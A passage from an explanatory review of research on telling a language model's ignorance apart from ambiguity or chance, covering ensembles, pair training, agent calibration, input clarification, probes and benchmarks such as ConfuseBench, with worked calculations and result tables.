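The question about "the game" is harder to diagnose because the result depends on who supplies the second answer. If two users type the same words and each has a game in mind, the correct start times match half the time, as with the coin. If both answers come from the same user, they always match, as with the treaty. A developer who collected only one kind of pair would confuse the game with either the coin or the treaty. Collecting both kinds would distinguish all three, but the developer would have to suspect ambiguity in advance. Neither second-order nor higher-order calibration indicates whether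 the user could resolve the ambiguity.

The guarantees are averages over questions like those in the training data, so they may not hold for an unusual question. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) focuses on that problem. It also calls for a joint distribution, but over questions and answers rather than over several answers to one question. A system could use this distribution to estimate how unusual a question is, which the paper calls domain uncertainty and treats as a third source of uncertainty, alongside epistemic and aleatoric. A system might need both kinds of joint distribution, since it could know that a question is familiar without knowing whether the answer is a matter of chance.

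### Methods that do without repeated answers

Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty learn from one answer per question. Some train a network to output a distribution over probabilities, which looks like the mixture that Ahdritz and colleagues want. But according to Johnson and colleagues, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2022 and 2023 that many of these methods do not reward faithful estimates of the network's uncertainty.

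A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a network gives equal weight to two possibilities, that the probability of "yes" is 90% and that it is 10%. If training scores the averaged prediction of 50%, the loss is 1 bit whatever the answer. The loss would also be 1 bit if the network falsely represented the probability as known to be exactly 50%, so this rule does not reward accurate reporting of uncertainty. If training instead scores the two possibilities separately and averages the results, the accurate report has a loss of ½ × (0.15 + 3.32) = 1.74 bits, while the false one still has a loss of only 1. The second rule would therefore train the network to understate its uncertainty about the probability.

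Ensembles avoid this problem by training several networks separately and using their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. Young proves that the disagreement can instead reflect the training procedure. One proof covers networks that learn from many simulated versions of the same problem. Young tested it on the world with two regions and a hidden switch, in the version where observations in the second region match the switch 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty there is 0.53 bits however long the networks train, but the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000.

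The networks agreed because each had learned the best single prediction, which is 50%. Representing their ignorance would have required half of them to predict 90% and the other half 10%, and each would have scored worse. Ordinary calibration tests would miss this failure because 50% is the correct figure. Testing pairs of observations would catch it, because two observations from the second region agree 82% of the time, while two flips of a fair coin agree 50% of the time.

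Young's other proof covers simple linear models with more parameters than training examples. Many such models can fit the data perfectly, and which one training finds depends on the random starting point. Doubling the spread of the starting points quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, though the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. Ensembles of 256 models matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%. Both set-ups are small and artificial, and Young places practical ensembles somewhere between them. The results show only that disagreement within an ensemble can fail to track ignorance.

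*JUCAL* points to the same weakness in practice. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate for other reasons, but those settings also affect how much the members of an ensemble disagree. The method corrects for this with two constants, one that sharpens or softens each member's prediction and one that widens or narrows the disagreement. In tests on classifying text, a corrected ensemble of five could outperform conventionally calibrated ensembles of up to 50. But the method picks both constants by how well the averaged prediction fits single answers, which can improve the prediction without guaranteeing that the method separates chance from ignorance correctly.

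Disagreement within an ensemble is also a limited measure of uncertainty. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando show that disagreement among M networks can add at most log M to the entropy, however strange the input. For five networks, that is 2.3 bits. They trained five networks on ordinary photographs and then mixed in pictures of house numbers. The networks did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers, and all five could be confidently wrong.

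A company that deploys one fixed language model has no ensemble, so the entropy split attributes all of the model's uncertainty to chance. Because pair training compares two predictions by the same network, it works with a single model and is more practical for large models, if the developer can get the pairs. Johnson and colleagues think collecting pairs for the final stage of training may be easier than changing a large model's design, though they had not yet tried it at that scale.

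### Does the output layer make separation impossible?

A popular argument holds that no such training could work, because of the last layer of a language model. This layer, the softmax, turns a score z for each possible token into a probability:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Because a model's token probabilities must add up to 1, the argument goes, a model that lacks a fact can only spread its probability over several tokens, as it also does when several answers are equally good. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando quote a narrower claim from a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and co-authors, that the entropy of a softmax output can reliably capture only aleatoric uncertainty.

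The argument is right about a single set of probabilities for a single answer, as the coin and the treaty show, but it does not follow that a model with a softmax layer cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The pair-trained image classifier of Johnson and colleagues ends in a softmax with one output for each pair of labels. For the coin, such a layer could put ¼ on each of the four pairs. For the treaty, it could put almost ½ on each matching pair and almost nothing on the others. (A softmax output can be arbitrarily close to zero but never exactly zero.) Osband and colleagues also build their joint predictions from softmax outputs.

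The softmax is also only the last step of the computation. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about the source of uncertainty that its output probabilities do not show.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of suitable data and training, which developers can change without replacing the softmax. An ordinary chatbot has not learned from independent pairs of answers. If someone shows it one answer and asks for another, it may repeat the first because it takes it as a hint, or because repetition is common in its training data. A change in its prediction after seeing an answer would then be poor evidence of ignorance.

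### From single steps to whole tasks

Joint predictions also matter for an agent on a long task, because many steps must all succeed. If an agent is 90% sure of each of ten independent steps, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten steps depend only on one fact that the agent is 90% sure of, the chance is 90%. The agent's confidence in each step is the same in both cases, but the source of its uncertainty differs.

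Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps and one fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated on each. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task, but the true chance is 50%. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The agent is still calibrated on each step and the product is 25% again, but the task can never succeed.

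The counterexample depends on what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues note that one could call a step successful only if it leaves the whole task achievable. In the version where the task always fails, no step would then count as a success, and the 50% estimate would be miscalibrated from the start. But an agent usually can't observe whether a task is still achievable, so it would have to estimate that, which is the original problem.

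They measured how much steps depend on one another in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. With Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without an error, but the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, multiplying gave 14%, and the true figure was 27%. Errors therefore tended to cluster in the same runs, and treating steps as independent made the agent look less reliable than it was.

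Overconfidence can have the opposite effect. In a separate test with chains of four unrelated questions, multiplying a model's stated confidences raised its calibration error from 16–20 percentage points on single questions to 36–53 points on whole chains. In the one condition where the errors were measurably correlated, accumulated overconfidence mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

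An agent can instead state, at each step, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose checking these forecasts against the final result with a measure they call trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, which applies the usual calibration error to forecasts made during the task.

Pooling all the steps can hide large errors, however. If an agent states 60% at every step of 200 runs, its forecast could be too low at step 1, where 140 of the 200 runs (70%) will succeed, and too high at step 4, where 40 of the 100 runs still going will succeed. The two steps together have 180 successes in 300 forecasts, exactly 60%, so the pooled error is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each stage, where a plus means overconfidence.

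Two of the four models tested answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document, with a limit of six steps per question. The other two worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +25 points | +61 points |
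| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models became more overconfident as the task went on. In ALFWorld, runs that succeed tend to finish early, so those still going near the limit mostly fail, and the models did not lower their forecasts nearly enough. The late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts, and the other three are open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so stronger agents may not show gaps of the same size.

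Standard recalibration did not solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, fitting one correction to all the forecasts cut the pooled error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only the pooled error would have missed the overconfidence.

Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a rule that used only the number of steps that had passed. In ALFWorld, this rule was better calibrated than both models and better at distinguishing runs that would succeed from those that would fail. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, so the runs it rated highly were more likely to fail than the ones it rated poorly. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked the runs better than the step count did, but they were much worse calibrated.

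The agents' stated confidence also gave little warning of their first mistakes. At the first mistaken step in ALFWorld, the two models' stated confidence in their action averaged 86% and 84%, but only 10% and 8% of those runs succeeded.

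## How well measurements separate ignorance from ambiguity in language models

Pair training helps only developers who can collect independent answers and retrain the model. Most people who use a language model can do neither, so researchers have looked for ways to find the source of uncertainty in models that are already trained. They have rewritten the question, shown the model possible answers, compared it with other models and examined its internal activity.

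### Rewriting the question

If a question is ambiguous, clarifying it should change the answer. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a measurement in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be that "this country" refers to the US. The model under test then answers the question several times with each clarification attached, and a further step groups the answers by meaning.

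Write Y for the answer and C for the clarification. Then

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)]

This is the standard entropy split with readings of the question in place of models of the world. The mutual information measures disagreement between readings, so Hou and colleagues call it aleatoric and call the remaining entropy epistemic. These labels are the reverse of the standard ones, as they are in the version that Li and colleagues use for agents.

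Suppose a user asks when two states signed "their treaty", but they signed two. The assistant is sure that the first dates from 1683 and is evenly split between 1701 and 1702 for the second. If both readings are equally likely, it gives 1683 a probability of ½ and each of the other years ¼, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Fixing the reading leaves 0 bits for the first treaty and 1 bit for the second, an average of 0.5. So

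1.5 = 1 + 0.5

with 1 bit from ambiguity and half a bit from ignorance. The assistant should ask which treaty the user means, and it may then have to look up the date.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that human annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains that annotators also wrote out the possible readings of each ambiguous query, with an answer to each. On 200 of these questions, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the mutual information separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.72. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of the answers but not its source, scored 0.55. The standard split, which used different sets of worked examples in the prompt as substitutes for different models, scored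 0.54.

When Hou and colleagues used the annotators' readings instead of GPT-4's, the AUROC rose to 0.90. The method's weak point is therefore finding the readings, which often takes knowledge. The AmbigQA paper notes that many of the ambiguities in its dataset become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know there are two games today cannot tell that "the game" is ambiguous. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions that Hou and colleagues generated to be plainly ambiguous, the method's AUROC was 0.81 with machine-written clarifications and 0.97 with the correct ones.

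The epistemic term is less trustworthy. It measures ignorance only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the term differs from the usual definition. Like the version by Li and colleagues, the method would count the full bit of uncertainty about a fair coin flip as ignorance, which could lead an assistant to search pointlessly for an answer.

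*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clarifications but measures spread differently. Grouping answers by meaning treats any two answers as either the same or different, so it can't reflect that "extremely high" is closer to "somewhat high" than to "moderate". The paper's method, Spectral Uncertainty, scores the similarity of every pair of answers, arranges the scores in a matrix, scales the matrix's eigenvalues to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy.

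For two answers with similarity s, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers (s = 0) give ½ and ½, which is an entropy of 1 bit. Identical answers (s = 1) give 1 and 0, which is 0 bits, or no uncertainty. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.47 bits, whereas grouping the answers would give either 0 or 1 bit.

The table shows how well three methods detected ambiguity in Walha and colleagues' tests, as AUROC. GPT-4o wrote the clarifications.

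| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | Input clarification | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AmbigInst, Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The new measure helps a great deal on deliberately ambiguous instructions but much less on real queries. It also requires up to 100 answers per question, ten for each of ten clarifications. Walha and colleagues tested the aleatoric part and the total, but not the epistemic part on its own.

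These scores are too low for the case discussed earlier in which lookups use few resources. In that case, a diagnosis had to be right more than 90% of the time on both kinds of question to beat looking everything up. A score that put 90% of ambiguous questions above some threshold and 90% of clear ones below it would correctly rank at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question, so its AUROC would be at least 0.81. No method in these tests came close to 0.81 on AmbigQA without human help.

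### Showing the model an answer

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) introduced iterative prompting, which repeats the same question with the model's own earlier answers added to the prompt. The idea is that if a model has learned the answer, or has learned that several answers are equally good, including one of them in the prompt should not change how it responds. If the model is guessing, its responses may shift toward whatever answer the prompt contains.

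The measure is how far the answers depend on one another, as Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) explain in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. For two successive answers, that is

I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ P(y₁, y₂) log₂ [P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁) P(y₂))]

The result is 1 bit if the model repeats whichever treaty date it was just shown, and 0 bits if its prediction for another coin toss stays at 50% after it is shown "heads".

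This closely resembles Johnson and colleagues' measure of cheating, but the model hasn't been trained on pairs, so it may be copying the answer it was shown. If seeing either side of the coin raised the model's probability for that side from 50% to 75%, the formula would give 0.19 bits of ignorance even though the model understands the coin perfectly.

Later assessments have been less enthusiastic. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) note in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the original gains came mainly on questions with several right answers, and that there was little benefit on ordinary questions with only one.

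### A larger model as the yardstick

Testing any of these methods requires knowing which uncertainties come from ignorance, but ordinary text doesn't label them. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) uses a larger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. A small model may be unsure how to continue both "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". A larger model should be confident about the first, which has one correct ending, and unsure about the second, which has many.

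One study ran LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. The researchers picked out tokens where the small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the small model's internal activity, to predict the label.

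The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's own entropy, so the internal activity contained information that the size of the uncertainty did not. Ahdritz and colleagues balanced the two labels and matched the preceding tokens to stop the probe from relying on shortcuts, such as that almost anything can follow a full stop. Without further training, the same probe reached 0.79 on code and 0.88 on text from question-and-answer forums. Results were weaker for Pythia, another family of models, with 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

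Those figures exclude tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. With those tokens included and a single cut-off at 1 bit, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no training. They put one of the small model's likely next tokens into a copy of the text, placed that copy before the original as if it were a separate document, and measured whether the model became more certain. The test reached an AUROC of about 0.7 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but only 0.56 when they left out the marker that separates documents. It failed on Pythia, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. A rise in certainty can therefore give some indication of ignorance, but its usefulness depends heavily on the model and the prompt format.

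Labeling uncertainty by comparison with a larger model can mislead an assistant about when to search. If neither model knows the date of an obscure treaty, both are unsure, and the uncertainty is labeled "aleatoric" even though the date could be looked up. An assistant relying on a probe that predicted these labels perfectly would not look up the facts that even large models lack. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model's ignorance adds errors to the labels. Larger models now exist and would give more accurate labels, but they would still lack facts that are not in any training text. The labels also apply to single tokens, whereas an assistant needs to know why it is uncertain about a whole answer.

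### Disagreement between models

Hamidieh and colleagues compare models of similar size instead. They score the similarity of answers from 0 to 1 and calculate

- own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers
- epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − own variation

This method counts variation among a model's own answers as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers "1684" while every other model answers "1683", and that different years count as having no similarity. The model's aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and its total uncertainty is 1, so subtracting gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1. Comparing models catches a consistent error that checking only the model's own answers would miss.

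The researchers used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summaries. Two answers from each model predicted errors better than ten answers from one model. Among the 5% of answers on which a model varied least, the epistemic score was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference shrank as the model's variation grew. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 version of the work, also reports that the score is most useful on tasks where the correct answer is nearly unique.

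This method can score ambiguity as ignorance. If one model always takes "the game" to mean the afternoon game and another always takes it to mean the evening game, each is consistent but they never agree. The epistemic score is then 1, although both models would give the right start time if the question specified which game. Models can also share a mistake, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

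### Distance from an ideal model

In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) study questions about a text supplied by the user or a search engine. They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. They approximate the true probabilities with the predictions the same model would make if given a perfect prompt. Nobody can find that prompt, but they prove that the distance is at most a constant times the difference between the model's internal states under the actual prompt and under the perfect one.

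They then assume that three features account for most of that difference: whether the model relies on the text, understands it and reports it honestly. They find the first by running the model with the instruction "look at the context" and again with "use your own knowledge", then subtracting one internal state from the other. They find the second by comparing runs with and without the correct answer in the text, and the third by comparing the instructions "be honest" and "be a liar". The uncertainty score is a weighted sum of the three features, and the procedure needs at most 256 labelled examples.

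With Llama-3.1-8B, the score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 on scientific papers, 0.78 on Wikipedia passages and 0.74 on stories. It was usually one of the two best methods. With Mistral-7B on stories, it reached only 0.65, against 0.75 for semantic entropy. Bakman and colleagues attribute this weaker result to texts too long for that model. The method is fast because the model doesn't have to generate repeated answers. The experiments tested whether the score predicts errors, but not whether it separates ignorance from ambiguity.

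### A test with known answer distributions

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built a direct test in *The Illusion of Certainty*, which compares a model's probabilities with the correct ones on questions that have several right answers. In their example, the question of which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has only one correct answer, while several drugs are reasonable answers to a question about medication for type 2.

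Write q for the true probability of each answer and p for the model's. Tomov and colleagues split total uncertainty as

−Σ q log₂ p = −Σ q log₂ q + Σ q log₂ (q/p)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. The second, which they call epistemic uncertainty, is the divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones, and it is zero only when the model has every probability right. Bakman and colleagues start from the same formula but have to approximate q.

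To estimate q, Tomov and colleagues counted how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. They searched for passages containing both the answer and keywords from the question, then used another model to check that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They reason that a model with unlimited training data would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, and they use Wikipedia as a proxy for that data.

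The two resulting datasets are MAQA∗, with 468 questions adapted from MAQA, and AmbigQA∗, with 2,553 adapted from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large bodies of text gave similar probabilities.

Tomov and colleagues tested three families of methods on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Three were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and three were versions trained to follow instructions.

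- The first family measures variation in the model's answers, as semantic entropy does. They put iterative prompting here too, though it doesn't quite fit.
- The second trains probes on the model's internal activity to predict the divergence directly.
- The third treats three different language models as an ensemble and calculates the mutual information.

The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true epistemic uncertainty. Random guessing would score 0.5. The comparison dataset is TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with one right answer each. The table gives the range of scores across the six models.

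| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble was the most reliable method on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA∗. Tomov and colleagues describe performance under ambiguity as close to random. This description fits MAQA∗ but slightly understates performance on AmbigQA∗, where semantic entropy reached 0.66 and 0.67 on two of the base models. Many AmbigQA∗ questions have one dominant answer, which makes them more like trivia questions.

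The contrast was sharper in larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA∗. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model has often learned none of the right answers, so the variation in its answers does reflect ignorance. A larger model has learned more of them, so more of the variation comes from there being several good answers. If the trend continues, entropy would be an even poorer guide to ignorance on questions with several good answers in today's strongest models, which are far larger than any in this test.

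### Why one right answer makes the problem easy

When a question has one right answer, its true probability is 1 and the epistemic term shrinks to

−log₂ p(right answer)

If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 50%, the right answer cannot have more than that, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. In general, when entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one. When entropy is low, the model is confident in one answer, and a well-trained model is seldom confidently wrong. Entropy therefore tends to be high when such a model does not know the answer and low when it does.

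When a question has several right answers, entropy can rank models in the wrong order of epistemic uncertainty. For example, for "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the Wikipedia counts give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that gives each name 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, but its epistemic uncertainty is only 0.09 bits because its probabilities are nearly right. A model that always answers "Elsa" has an entropy of 0 and an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.3 bits. The test treats an answer the model never gives as having a probability of 1%, since the epistemic uncertainty would otherwise be infinite.

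Tomov and colleagues prove that the problem affects every score computed from the model's answer probabilities. For any prediction over K possible answers, some true distribution would make the model's epistemic uncertainty zero, and another would make it at least log₂ K. The proof formalizes the argument about the coin and the treaty, where equal probabilities had different sources.

The mutual information of an ensemble can never exceed the entropy of its averaged prediction. If a question has only one right answer, high mutual information therefore implies high entropy, which implies ignorance. This inference fails when there are several right answers, because high entropy can then be correct. For example, if one model always answers "heads" for a fair coin and another always answers "tails", the mutual information is 1 bit, but their averaged prediction is exactly right.

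This counterexample proves less than the result about answer probabilities, because it shows only that an ensemble's mutual information can be wrong about a question, not that it must be wrong on average. With higher-order calibration, the mutual information equals, on average, the divergence that this test measures. Three language models from different companies lack this calibration, and their near-random scores show how much it matters. For probes, Tomov and colleagues have experimental evidence of failure but no proof.

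### What defenders of the methods could reply

The strongest objection is that the test can count a model as ignorant when its answers are correct. A model that always answers "Elsa" when someone asks for one princess has made no mistake and would gain nothing from a search, but the test gives it a high epistemic uncertainty because it does not reproduce Wikipedia's frequencies. This affects the instruction-trained models most, since they gave the same answer almost every time on most questions. Tomov and colleagues see this repetition as a defect because the model's probabilities no longer represent the range of right answers. For an assistant deciding whether to search, it would be more useful to estimate the probability that the model puts on wrong answers.

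Base models do vary their answers, yet semantic entropy still scored only 0.52 to 0.59 for them on MAQA∗, so the objection doesn't explain the methods' poor results. Errors in the Wikipedia counts don't seem to explain them either, because most scores fell further when Tomov and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the counts with Gemma 3 12B.

The test does not include Hou and colleagues' input clarification or Walha and colleagues' Spectral Uncertainty. Both methods look for different readings of a question, but many of the test's questions have one clear reading and several right answers. No clarification of "name one component of the fire triangle" favours heat over fuel, so the mutual information is zero and input clarification assigns all of the entropy to ignorance. Its epistemic estimate is then the same entropy that did poorly in the test. Input clarification may work well for ambiguous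 phrases such as "the game" and still mislead an assistant about questions with several right answers.

The poor results of iterative prompting are harder to excuse, because Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors designed it for questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues used ten samples per question for it and 30 for semantic entropy, but ten were enough for good scores on TriviaQA. The method assumes that a model that has learned the right answer will keep giving it even when the prompt contains a wrong one. Tomov and colleagues suspect that this assumption is false, and cite research on how models respond to prompts that contradict what they have learned.

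The case against probes is weaker. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a larger model would be confident, which depends mostly on whether the text has one natural continuation. Tomov and colleagues trained theirs to predict a divergence that also depends on how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. A probe could do the first task well and the second badly. Tomov and colleagues also used small training sets, with about 312 questions at a time for MAQA∗, although their probes did little better on AmbigQA∗ with more than five times as many.

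This criticism applies least to Hamidieh and colleagues, who already say that disagreement between models is most informative when a question has one correct answer.

### Methods that estimate ambiguity separately

Tomov and colleagues conclude that developers should build uncertainty into training, and mention learning from pairs of answers as one way. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) instead freeze a language model and add two small networks that share no trainable parameters. The first estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning to predict how much human labels or recorded answers vary. For example, if three of five annotators call a restaurant review positive and two call it unclear, this network learns to output the entropy of that 3–2 split. The second estimates epistemic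 uncertainty by learning to predict the system's own errors.

The impossibility proof does not apply here because neither estimate is a function of the answer probabilities alone. On five benchmarks, the two estimates were far less correlated than those of older methods, whose correlations were above 0.7. On MAQA∗, the aleatoric estimate followed the entropy of the recorded answers. But Mukherjee and colleagues point out that two estimates can be uncorrelated and both be wrong. These results do not show that the approach can rank questions by how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, which the other methods failed to do. The approach also needs labels that show how much the answers vary, so it still requires more than one answer per question.

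Staliūnaitė and colleagues set the more modest goal of predicting whether an answer is wrong. They tested six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and iterative prompting, on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. High semantic entropy meant a high error rate on clear questions, but on questions that looked ambiguous, the error rate was similar whether the entropy was high or low.

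They therefore trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, with a separate model to estimate how ambiguous each question is. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two, so a question with a 70% chance of being ambiguous gets 70% of its prediction from the first. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, information about ambiguity improved some scores by more than 10 points. It helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions turn out to be ambiguous. (The TriviaQA scores in the test by Tomov and colleagues therefore come from questions that are not all as clear as the test assumes.)

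Detecting ambiguity is still hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model's internal activity identified ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with about 0.55 for each of the six uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, and on a small set of questions with conflicting evidence, no method exceeded 0.60. An assistant could still use such a rough estimate to decide how much weight to give its own uncertainty. If its answers to a question vary widely, it has good reason to search when the question looks clear, but when the question looks ambiguous, the variation is only weak evidence that it is about to make a mistake.

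## Whether models can report why they are uncertain

The simplest way to find out why a model is uncertain would be to ask it, but its answer may be wrong. A chatbot can write "I'm not sure which game you mean" or "I don't remember the year", and either remark could help in deciding what to do next. Even when the remark is correct, the model may not have based it on anything it can detect about itself.

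### Asking a model to choose its own remedy

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfuseBench, a test with 650 questions that models get wrong for one of three reasons. The model has to choose between searching, reasoning step by step and asking the user a question. Searching is the right response when the model lacks a document, reasoning when it has the documents but cannot work out the answer, and asking when the question is ambiguous.

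The researchers sorted the questions by what a model would need to answer them. If a model failed even with the right documents, they attributed the failure to its capability. If it succeeded with those documents but failed after they replaced some of them with others, they attributed the failure to the missing documents. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and made more by having GPT-4o remove details from clear questions in four other datasets. They kept the ambiguous questions that a model could answer only after a clarification. These labels avoid the dispute over what counts as aleatoric, and they resemble the value of information more than the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

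Of the 650 questions, 250 are ambiguous, so a model that always said the question was ambiguous would be right 38% of the time. When asked directly, Llama-3-70B chose correctly 41% of the time, GPT-4o 49% and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, 55%.

Most of the errors came from attributing uncertainty to an ambiguous question too often. Llama-3-70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions, but only 12% of the cases with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its capability. Only 39% of the questions it called ambiguous were ambiguous, which means that it gave that label to about 96% of all the questions. Two 7-billion-parameter models were nearly as bad. GPT-4o called roughly 71% of the questions ambiguous and was correct on 41% of those, barely above the 38% that random labelling would achieve.

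In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the documents supplied are about classes in London. The model may ask whether the user means London. Liu and colleagues think it gives the documents more weight than the question, so it tries to change the user's request instead of searching again. They say the models' reluctance to admit limited capability resembles overconfidence.

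### Judging the source from a follow-up question

Liu and colleagues found that even weak models could write sensible follow-up questions, and used these questions to diagnose why a model is uncertain. The model writes the follow-up question it would need answered. If this merely repeats the original question, the problem is probably the model's capability. If the follow-up question has one factual answer, the system should search for it, and if several answers would be acceptable, it should ask the user.

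A further test helps when it is unclear whether to search or ask. The researchers give the model a made-up answer to its follow-up question and request a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model that has seen "New York" can easily offer "London". If the follow-up is to find yoga classes in New York, a model that knows of none tends to repeat the answer it was shown. This test is related to iterative prompting but uses a smaller, simpler question.

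The table shows how often each model identified the right source.

| Model | Asked directly | Judged from the follow-up question | With the made-up answer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 57% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | 41% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 48% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 53% | 55% |

Every model improved, and Llama-3-70B gained 14 points. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B to write better follow-up questions by rewarding those that led to a right answer after a search or a reply from a simulated user. When GPT-4o made the diagnosis and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the questions, this training raised accuracy from 54% to 61%, the same as when GPT-4o did both.

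A theorem in the paper supports the method, but only weakly. It limits the difference in uncertainty between the follow-up question and the original to −log p, where p is the chance that the model writes the ideal follow-up. If p is 50%, the two can differ by one bit, which is the total uncertainty in each of the coin, treaty and "the game" examples.

ConfuseBench also leaves out questions like the coin toss, for which none of the three remedies would work. The made-up answer would probably mislead the system on such a question, because a model that has just read "heads" can easily suggest "tails". The system would then treat the question as ambiguous and ask the user. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may score much higher.

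### Reading the disagreements among answers

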